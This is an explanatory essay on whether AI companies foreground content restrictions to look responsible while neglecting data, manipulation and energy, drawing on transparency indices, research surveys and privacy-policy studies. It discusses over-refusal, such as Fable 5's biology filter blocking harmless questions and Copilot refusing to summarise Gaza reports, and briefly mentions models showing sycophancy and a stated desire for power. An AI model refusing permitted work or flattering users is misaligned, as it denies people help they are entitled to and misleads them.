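# Do AI companies use content restrictions to look responsible while neglecting data, manipulation and energy?

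## What is the complaint, and which restrictions is it about?

A content restriction is any measure that stops an AI system from producing certain material. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot restrict help with weapons, malware, fraud and much else, and they publish a lot about how they do it. Critics say these restrictions also protect the companies' reputations. They argue that a company whose chatbot refuses to write malware looks responsible, and so faces less criticism over how it handles personal data, how it influences its users, and how much energy and water it uses. Defenders reply that the restrictions prevent real harm and that people should judge them by that.

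The best-known restriction is the refusal, in which a model visibly declines to do what a user asks. OpenAI published an ordinary example in *From hard refusals to safe-completions* in August 2025, when it released its model GPT-5. A user asks what current, battery and wiring will reliably set off small pyrotechnic charges from 25 metres away. Someone preparing a July 4th display might ask this, and so might someone building a bomb. GPT-5's reply opens with an apology and withholds the figures, on the ground that they "could enable harmful or unsafe use". It then points to fire-safety codes and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offers to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

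The user can see from this that OpenAI worries about explosives. The exchange doesn't show where OpenAI stores the conversation, how long it keeps it or who may read it. It also doesn't show how the company tuned the model's manner, whether it did so to bring people back, or how much electricity the answer used. Industry practitioners who took part in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) worried about AI's energy demand and about how little companies disclose of its environmental footprint. One remarked that data centres in Ireland use more electricity than private homes.

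Even a safeguard can have one part that users come across by accident and another that they find only if they look for it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people whose prompts set off a safety filter could get a message that a less capable model was answering. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the release, reported that with the launch Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days on models of that class.

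### How companies make content restrictions

The work starts with a usage policy, the company's published list of what users may and may not do with its models. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team that writes the policy considers five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. Outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health then test the model with difficult prompts, and Anthropic uses their findings to revise the rules. Before the 2024 US election, for example, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information, then added a banner that sent voters to a more reliable source.

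These policies cover more than forbidden topics. When businesses use Claude to give consumers legal, financial or employment-related help, Anthropic requires them to keep a human involved and disclose the use of AI. Psychological harm and autonomy are on the list of five, so the people who write the restrictions are, at least on paper, responsible for part of what critics mean by manipulation. Most companies also make users accept terms of use, a contract that protects the platform as well as its users and third parties (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026).

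Training then builds the rules into the model. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the usual two steps. The model first learns from example prompts paired with ideal responses. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. For years, models were trained either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. A model trained this way could refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. OpenAI's older model o3, trained this way, treated the fireworks question as innocent and gave the full specification.

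OpenAI's newer method, which it calls safe-completion, scores the answer instead of the prompt. It penalizes answers that break the company's rules, with larger penalties for more severe breaches, and gives answers that stay within the rules more reward the more helpful they are. A refusal counts as helpful if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. A restriction can therefore apply to part of a reply, as it did with the fireworks, instead of requiring the model to refuse altogether.

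Companies also put filters around the model. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output for particular kinds of violation. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1. For images of child sexual abuse, the company uses a simpler method, comparing digital fingerprints of uploaded pictures with a database of known material. When a classifier flags something, the system can give the model extra instructions, stop the answer, or pass the request to a weaker model.

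Companies choose how much such a filter blocks. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and the filter caught people asking about their lab results or symptoms. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that dangerous and beneficial work can look the same from outside. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The company therefore deliberately blocked some requests that were very likely harmless. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology-related requests handed to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

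Some of these filters do not obviously concern danger to the public. The ones on Fable 5 also flag requests related to distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's investment, though it may also have other effects.

The last restriction is enforcement against accounts. Companies look for patterns across many conversations, warn users, and close accounts in severe cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's approach to cybersecurity as trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection. The Astra model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

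Ordinary users see very little of this. Few read a usage policy, fewer lose an account, and the investigators who trace spam networks or hacking groups work out of view. Users do notice when a model refuses a request in the middle of a task, often when they have no bad intentions. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI similarly warned that GPT-6 Astra's checks may interrupt tasks that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity. Companies do try to reduce over-refusal, and OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor while handling unsafe ones better. But people remember over-refusals, which have shaped what they think AI companies mean by safety.

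El Touny, condensing an earlier 16-part classification, separates refusals where the model *should not* answer from refusals where it *cannot*. A chatbot may turn down a request because it can't draw pictures or doesn't know last week's news, but those refusals aren't content restrictions. The complaint concerns the "should not" refusals, which are made on grounds of law, privacy, dangerous information, offensive material or a developer's instruction.

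### Ethics-washing

The complaint predates chatbots. In 2018 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, described a conference panel on ethics at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. At the time, DeepMind was in the middle of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which it had received without a legal basis. The speaker blamed the British government for this. The later argument about chatbots similarly contrasts companies' displays of ethics with their problems over data.

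Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, used the panel to make a point about law. Companies and governments, he argued, were turning to ethics because it was easier than regulation. He took the word "ethics-washing" from a talk that Chris Marsden had given in Cambridge that May. It means using ethical language or bodies to gain reputation or avoid regulation without binding changes in conduct. Wagner did not think that all corporate ethics was of this sort, and he offered six minimum conditions for taking a scheme seriously:

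- outsiders take part early and regularly;
- someone independent can oversee it;
- the reasons for decisions are open to inspection;
- the standards are stable, and their selection can be justified;
- ethics does not stand in for fundamental rights;
- the scheme states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

Usage policies do not fit the stability condition well. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" that changes as the risks do. This is a sensible way to deal with a fast-moving technology, but it also leaves the company free to change what it has promised.

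As accusations of ethics washing caught on, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warned that critics had grown so used to seeing through corporate ethics that they had begun to dismiss all ethical argument as a cover story. Bietti called this "ethics bashing" and wanted to return to using moral philosophy to judge which policies are good. By contrast, Tafani's *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* calls algorithmic fairness and value alignment "a tool of distraction to avoid legal regulation", which lets technology companies replace expensive questions of injustice with technical ones. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) applies the term "ethics washing" to the present industry and finds that talk of safety and risk dominates OpenAI's public communication, while the word "ethics" hardly appears.

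### Safetywashing and safety theater

People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe developed a parallel vocabulary. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, opened with the oil company Chevron, which owns two acres of a butterfly reserve in southern California. Chevron spends little on upkeep and has spent many millions on television advertisements about the reserve, though Scholl said his source might be unreliable. He expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His example, which did not involve refusals, was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

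Content restrictions came up in January 2023, when a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum listed ways a company might safetywash. It could pick whichever idea of safety suited it, publicise a safety team that had no power, or say "safety" when it meant that its model was unbiased and inoffensive. One reader objected that anyone can check an oil company's emissions, whereas nobody agrees on the right way to make AI safe, so the word might be used to attack people who take a different approach. The same reader thought that learning to make a model harmless now was useful practice for later. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) has since used the term in a narrower, technical sense, for gains in general capability that researchers present as advances in safety.

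The attack on refusals themselves came from a LessWrong user called Yitz. The full title of the September 2022 post continues "Causing Reputational Damage", and the damage in question is to the AI safety movement. Yitz (2022), in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater*, was writing about image generators that blocked nudity or famous faces, and gave three main reasons against presenting such blocks as safety:

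- Blocks of this kind protect the company from liability more than they protect anyone from harm. Once a company has shown what its model can do and described how it works, others will copy it within months and leave the blocks out.
- A filter hides bad outputs without changing the model that generates them, so it creates an illusion of safety.
- People who meet silly refusals under the label "AI safety" learn to dismiss the whole subject, including the part about catastrophe.

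Yitz compared all this to "hygiene theater" during the Covid-19 pandemic, which the post says made people lose trust in public health institutions. Some commenters disagreed, saying that companies were responding sensibly to the press, which had harshly criticized Microsoft after trolls got its chatbot Tay to post racist tweets. Another pointed out that a faked image can hurt someone who never used the product, so the company's liability isn't the only concern.

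Refusals can shield a company's reputation, as the complaint claims, only if they earn the company some credit. But Yitz believed that most people see refusals as censorship, and that they hurt the company's reputation instead.

### What the critics want

A quite different group of critics has since taken up the word "theater". In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) argue that chatbots with human-like personalities encourage attachment, which lets companies extract more value from each conversation. They argue that safety work refines the same personality, so it may strengthen the attachment it should guard against while shifting responsibility to users. They want outside monitoring and limits on the incentive to extract value. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) charges more bluntly that institutions design for engagement and then pose as the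 authorities on when a user's attachment has gone too far. It also criticizes universities for giving lonely students chatbots with names and sympathetic manners.

A related complaint is about who decides which risks are tolerable. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are plans for testing their models for severe risks and responding to any they find. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that these frameworks leave that decision to the party whose conduct is in question. Like Wagner, Singhal wants someone outside the company to have a say, so changing how often models refuse requests would not satisfy either of them.

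Scholl and the people around him had other priorities. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can regard a slur filter as a distraction, but may well regard disputes over chat logs or electricity bills as distractions too.

El Touny wants access to material that chatbots restrict. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, giving "blocked content" as the reason. It declined again when El Touny repeated the request before submitting the paper. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. El Touny thinks companies refuse such requests to protect their reputation and limit their liability, and would have preferred a warning about graphic material, an age check or a proper explanation. The evidence, a handful of chats and a small survey, is enough to show that companies restrict different content, but not why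 Microsoft blocked these summaries.

The biology filter on Fable 5 shows that a company could fully meet one critic's demands without satisfying the others. Yitz argued that if a capability is really dangerous, the moral choice is to withhold the model entirely. Anthropic considered withholding Fable 5 until the filter was more precise, but decided against it because that would have delayed general access by weeks or months. El Touny's argument points towards a narrower filter with a better explanation. The filter would hardly matter to Maeda and Buening, because it doesn't change the chatbot's personality.

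### Four claims and a rival

People often make the complaint in a single sentence, but it contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Companies foreground content restrictions.** When they present themselves as safe or responsible, they give restrictions more room than data, manipulation or energy. Counting what they publish can test this.
2. **Companies neglect data, manipulation and energy.** This is about conduct, and the answer may differ by issue and by company. Silence is not proof, because a company can do a lot about a problem and publish little.
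3. **The foregrounding makes the neglect easier to overlook.** This is a claim about cause and effect in an audience. It requires some comparison with what journalists, regulators or users would have noticed otherwise.
4. **Companies intend this.** Here the evidence would have to bear on motive: internal documents, testimony, or a pattern of decisions that is hard to explain in any other way.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Companies might talk mostly about refusals and neglect their energy use without the talk affecting who notices the neglect. The talk might also distract people without anyone planning it, for instance because reporters keep asking about offensive outputs and companies keep answering. Or a company might hope that its restrictions will shield it from criticism and find that they don't, which is roughly what would happen if Yitz was right about how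 the public sees refusals.

The rival claim, that restrictions reduce harm, could be true even if all four parts of the complaint are also true. Anthropic makes this claim strongly for biology, saying that without safeguards, Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Suppose a company's filter does stop someone from getting help with a pathogen. The company could still have put the filter at the top of its launch announcement and published nothing about its electricity use. Reporters could still have written about the filter and overlooked the electricity, as the communications staff had planned.

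Scholl allowed for the same overlap in his original comparison. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels save on laundry and look green, and he guessed that the signs also help the environment a little. Aaronson and Moreno describe the commercial version, in which companies that protect their users may gain trust, deal with legal trouble earlier, and attract safety-conscious customers, so a good reputation could help pay for the protection.

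Only the stronger charge that the restrictions are *nothing but* show would conflict with the rival claim. Motive still matters somewhat, because a company that mainly wants credit has a reason to prefer restrictions that people notice over restrictions that work, and a refusal is much easier to notice than an investigator closing down a fraud ring.

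## What do AI companies discuss, study and disclose as safety?

The complaint's first claim is that companies that want to look responsible give content restrictions more space than data, manipulation or energy. Several groups of researchers have reviewed what companies publish, including web pages, research papers and disclosures about particular models. Their results show much about what companies count as safety and what they leave out, but none of the groups set out to test this claim or measured how much space companies give refusals compared with electricity.

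### Public statements

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for pages containing any of seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top results, and removed duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. About half of the remaining documents were short updates on policies, committees and safety measures, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording gives authority to some people and sidelines others.

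Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used "safety" for far more than refusals. Anthropic wrote about bioweapons, and about models that show "sycophancy and a stated desire for power". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Google wrote about bias, misinformation, and users who trust a machine too much. OpenAI told business customers that it does not train its models on their data by default, and the companies pointed to their compliance with privacy law. They also discussed content restrictions, including Google's list of prohibited uses and Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer what it should refuse.

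But a company can discuss a subject without answering the criticism. Maeda and Buening object that companies profit from users' attachment to chatbots, while Anthropic mentioned sycophancy as an example of models departing from their designers' intentions. OpenAI's promise about training data was to organisations and does not help someone using ChatGPT at home.

The themes that De and colleagues report don't include energy or water. This is weak evidence of neglect, because searching for "harm" and "trust" is a poor way to find a company's sustainability pages, but it does suggest that companies don't think of energy as a safety matter. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies from outside, also doesn't cover energy or water in any of its 37 indicators.

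The study's main finding is that all three companies wrote at length about responsibility but were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues take to mean the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies spread responsibility widely, saying that governments should act promptly, researchers should collaborate, and users should follow the rules and report problems. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, and to change the law only after thorough research has shown that existing law fails. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

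De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as diligent while leaving open who would face consequences. That seems a fair description of the texts, but it is harder to say how much it proves, since responsibility for a widely used technology is shared and a company's lawyers would be unlikely to let it accept liability in a blog post. Google also wrote that leaving some decisions about AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". The researchers used a broad idea of safety that includes equal access, transparency and accountability, and most corporate statements would fall short of it. They describe their readings as interpretive and not generalisable, and they don't report what share of the text covered each subject.

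Counting words avoids some of these problems but creates others. Wilfley and colleagues collected the 424 articles that OpenAI posted in the news and research sections of its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contain any form of "ethic", and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces that OpenAI has hired a compliance officer whose old job title at Uber included the word. By contrast, "safe" and its variants appear 687 times in 2024 alone, and "risk" 386 times.

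A count like this doesn't show what "safe" refers to. In the same data, OpenAI used the word "policy" 143 times in 2017, ten times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024, but its main meaning changed. In 2017 OpenAI was publishing a lot of research on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward and a "policy" is the rule by which it picks its next action. By 2024 the company was mostly writing about usage policies and proposals to governments. "Safe" has a small peak in 2019, the year OpenAI released Safety Gym, a piece of research software. The 687 uses in 2024 could refer to refusals, bioweapons, children, safe data storage or the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

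The yearly totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so part of the rise may come from OpenAI putting more on its website. None of the nine terms that Wilfley and colleagues tabulate by year is about privacy, manipulation or energy.

Wilfley and colleagues interpret these results as ethics-washing, which is a little odd, because OpenAI hardly uses ethical language. They could answer that "safety" now serves the same purpose, and that it favours technical staff over people who raise questions of justice. That may be right, but then the charge of ethics-washing depends on what OpenAI does in the name of safety. OpenAI's use of ethical language also seems to depend on the audience. Among 180 OpenAI research publications, 31 used a form of "ethic", a share more than four times as high as on the website. Of the three that used it most, OpenAI wrote two with outside partners.

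### Research papers

A company might advertise one kind of safety and research another. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 with corporate authors and 795 with academic ones. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a fraction of it.

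Corporate safety research mostly covered alignment and testing models before release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where a model already in use could do damage: medicine, finance, misinformation, factual accuracy, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, copyright, disclosure and auditing, and effects on behaviour. About 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers fell into at least one area.

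These percentages are shares of all the generative-AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety. After the adjustment for authorship, they represent 67 of 1,527 corporate papers and 217 of 3,578 academic papers.

Strauss and colleagues say that corporate labs "severely neglect" these risks, and they put much of the blame on commercial incentives. But universities don't sell chatbots, so if protecting a product were the main reason researchers avoided persuasion and misinformation, academics should have studied these topics far more than companies did. Academics devoted only 6% of their papers to them.

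Companies and universities devoted about the same share of their papers to effects on behaviour, the area closest to manipulation. Companies produced six such papers and universities 16, about 0.4% of each group's output. The search terms for this area included sycophancy, persuasion and addictive design. Other researchers had cited the six corporate papers nearly three times as often as the 16 academic ones. None of the papers from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

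The gap between companies and universities comes mainly from medicine and misinformation, each of which was the subject of about 1.5% of academic papers and little more than 0.5% of corporate ones. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to factual accuracy as universities did. This uneven pattern is better evidence of a commercial motive than the overall totals are. A chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, so its maker has good reason to work on accuracy even without outside scrutiny. However, the corporate figures for medicine and misinformation are based on nine and eight papers respectively.

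Strauss and colleagues respond to the comparison with universities by pointing out that only the companies can see how people use their chatbots, while outsiders have to work with incident reports and a few old collections of conversations. Academics might study persuasion much more if they could get the data, in which case the companies' secrecy is holding down both percentages. Strauss and colleagues also suggest that a concern with existential risk spread from companies to universities and directed attention to the model itself. People with this concern may have the wrong priorities, but they aren't necessarily trying to protect a company's sales.

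The database also contains little evidence that companies put content restrictions first. Only four of its papers are about moderation or filtering, and two of those concern Google's advertising business. Some alignment research covers teaching models when to refuse, but companies had published very little research on the filters that their users encounter.

These figures are not a full account of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and in which OpenAI has acknowledged the risk of persuasion. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, such as "flattery" or "emotional reliance". The eight areas did not include energy or privacy, though Google DeepMind publishes a fair amount on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues connect with its interest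 in selling secure cloud services.

### Disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to directly testing the first claim because it applies one method to usage policies, safeguards, data and energy. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, each worth one point. The questions included whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data, discloses how much energy it used in training, and publishes statistics on how it enforces its usage policy. Companies earn points for disclosure, so a company could earn one by openly describing a bad practice.

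Seven companies each filled in a report on their flagship model. The researchers compiled reports for the other six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. IBM scored highest with 95. Google got 41, OpenAI got 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

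The differences between subjects matter more here than the overall scores. The table below shows the share of available points that Wan and colleagues awarded on each subject, as an average for all 13 companies and individually for five well-known ones.

| Subject | Average | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in products and for outside developers | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
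| Usage policy | 69% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Safeguards in the model itself | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power, including energy and water | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
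| How people use the model | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What the training data contain | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose is close to what the critics would expect. OpenAI got at least 60% of the points on every subject related to restrictions and risks, but 8% on where its training data came from and 0% on both what the data contain and computing power. Anthropic's scores follow the same pattern. All 13 companies publish what their users may and may not do.

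Across the whole industry, by contrast, the average score for risks is 32%, almost the same as for acquiring data, and the score for safeguards in the model is only a little higher. Companies disclose much more about their rules than about whether the rules work. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed tests of how effective their safeguards are, and no company gave outsiders what they would need to repeat such tests. Meta and xAI scored zero for the safeguards in their models, so if they use restrictions to look responsible, they disclose little detail about them.

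A list of forbidden uses costs almost nothing to publish and helps a company in court, while publishing the results of risk tests can invite lawsuits from people whom those risks have harmed. Wan and colleagues found that disclosure was generally high on subjects that were basic, visible to users or required by law, and low on consequences after release.

Companies also have reasons unrelated to refusals for keeping quiet about data and computing power. Several are fighting copyright suits over their training data. Google told the researchers that details of its data could help someone poison it, that figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets, and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. IBM, however, earned every available point on data, computing power and the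 other resources that go into a model, so a company can disclose all this and stay in business. IBM sells to other companies, which take on some of the risk themselves and, unlike most ordinary chatbot users, ask questions before they buy.

Reputation may still affect how much companies disclose overall. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for the top.

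The index covers manipulation less thoroughly. None of its 100 questions mentions persuasion, sycophancy or emotional dependence. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had published significantly more than Anthropic about chatbots and mental health, but the scoring gave it no credit for this. They also note that Google's latest safety framework mentions harmful manipulation, which the European Union's code of practice for AI companies lists as a systemic risk. Regulators' lists of risks may partly shape what companies call safety.

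Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon emissions or water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results. They were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The scoring rules were lenient, since a company that rents its computers could earn a point by explaining that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it. IBM and Writer, another company that sells to businesses, gave figures for both energy and water. Meta reported that training its model had emitted the equivalent of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, but it put the total at zero under a different accounting method because it matches its electricity use with clean energy.

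These questions were only about building the flagship model, so the ten companies may have said something about energy elsewhere. Some companies publish the footprint of an average chatbot exchange, but Wan and colleagues consider this incomplete because it leaves out training and because most companies do not reveal how many exchanges there are. Still, none of the ten took a direct opportunity to say how much energy they had used to build their flagship model, although several disclosed a full set of usage rules.

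### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, which is a sign of declining transparency, according to the announcement. Part of the drop comes from a harder test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

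The change in the average score also reflects a change in which companies were included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index with an average of about 21, while five companies from the previous year dropped out. The nine companies included in both years lost only five or six points on average. Some of that loss may be due to how the researchers got their information. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as high as those from companies, partly because the researchers couldn't find unpublished information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, which is itself a loss of openness.

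The changes in method do not explain everything. IBM and Writer improved by 31 and 16 points on the harder test, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped reporting the energy use and emissions of its training.

Some of the lost information was about content restrictions. Meta listed the kinds of material it restricted for Llama 2, from terrorism to unqualified medical advice, but published nothing similar for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it warns, suspends and bans users who break its rules, but gave much less detail in the one for o3. A company that used its restrictions to look responsible would have little reason to disclose less about them, unless it thought its intended audience didn't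 read system cards.

No 2026 edition of the index appears to be out yet, and the companies have since replaced all the chatbot models that the 2025 edition scored. Scores could change in the next edition, particularly on data. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores on data, which companies have been most secretive about since the index began, but they make no such prediction for energy.

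## Do AI companies leave data practices unaddressed?

The low scores for data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index measure what companies disclose about data, not what they do with it. The complaint about what they do combines several practices. Companies take books, web pages and other material to train their models. They store users' conversations with chatbots, have people read some of them, and train models on many of them. Some have begun using conversations to choose advertisements. Training on web pages can affect people who have never used a chatbot, while chat storage and advertising mainly affect users.

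### Material taken for training

Much of a chatbot's training material comes from the web. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that five of six large US developers acknowledge this in their policies, and that OpenAI and Meta add that the material may include personal information. Amazon's privacy policy doesn't mention AI training. OpenAI gives the most detail, saying it excludes paywalled and dark web material.

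Privacy law gives Americans little protection here. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest consumer privacy law in the country, excludes most publicly available information. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, covers this information, but companies that mention the GDPR in their policies rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a business process data it needs unless doing so seriously harms people's rights.

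Anthropic says it trains its models not to disclose or repeat personal data from their training, even when asked. This content restriction serves as a data protection measure. It has some value, because reciting a stranger's address does more harm than declining to. But it limits only what the model outputs, not what the company collects, and King and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly got past such safeguards. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis cites Stanford and Yale researchers who got leading models to reproduce thousands of words of their training data.

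Copyright holders have forced more change than privacy campaigners. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used for training. A federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep as a library was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The outcome depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, so under the same ruling a company may still train on books it buys and scans.

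There has been no equivalent case over personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies, including Rite Aid and the former Weight Watchers, delete the personal data they had used to train AI systems and the resulting algorithms. As of 2025, the agency had not acted against a large chatbot developer over privacy, though it has since opened a consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

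Companies also pay for some of their data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta say they license data, and Google has reportedly licensed posts from Reddit. No law required these deals, but they aren't clear evidence of concern for the people who produced the material. The money for a Reddit licence goes to Reddit rather than to the users who wrote the posts. Developers told reporters that they had already scraped as much English text from the web as they could, so they needed new sources, and copyright suits gave them another reason to pay.

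Two laws now require some disclosure about training data. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. King and colleagues expected it to have little effect, because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. The European Union's version has a template in which companies list their main sources, including the most heavily scraped web domains, and state whether they trained on their users' data. Both laws make more information about training data public without preventing a company from using any of it.

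### What happens to users' chats

King and colleagues focused on conversations with chatbots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by one estimate account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find the policies a new user would see. This gave them 28 documents, which they coded by hand using categories drawn mostly from California's privacy law, with some from the GDPR and some of their own for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

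All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't address the matter. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using conversations to improve services, "including AI models", and marked Amazon as "not specified" in their summary table. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta gave no fixed period, saying only that it kept information as long as it needed it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its interests or those of others.

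Four companies appeared to train on children's chats, but their practices differed. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI trained on children's chats because they accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for them. The paper is inconsistent about Amazon, which its table lists as not allowing accounts for that age group. Microsoft accepted teenagers but said it did not train on their chats. Anthropic accepted only adults but did not check anyone's age at sign-up.

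These findings cover policies, and a company may handle chats more carefully than its policy requires. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them. Other companies may do the same, though a privacy policy is the obvious place to say so. Users would also struggle to piece together OpenAI's rules, which were spread over at least six documents.

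AI companies generally exclude business customers' conversations from training unless those customers opt in, but individual users, who have the least bargaining power, have to find a setting to opt out. OpenAI labelled that setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make users feel guilty about switching it off.

In a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, Christakis found that all five still train on consumer chats by default. He says users of all five can opt out, but Aaronson and Moreno found no opt-out at DeepSeek in December 2025. Christakis also says that at two or more providers, when users who have opted out click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company can train on the whole conversation without warning them.

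The table below combines findings from Christakis and from King and colleagues with Anthropic's current rules. The entries for Copilot, Meta AI and Nova date from May 2025, as do all retention periods except Claude's, so some may have changed.

| Chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default | How users opt out | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Privacy setting | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years for training |
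| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Privacy setting | Some indefinitely |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Turning off "Keep Activity", which generally stops Google saving chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years if a reviewer has read them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Privacy setting | For a limited time |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | Some or all indefinitely |
| Nova (Amazon) | Probably | Not stated | Some indefinitely |

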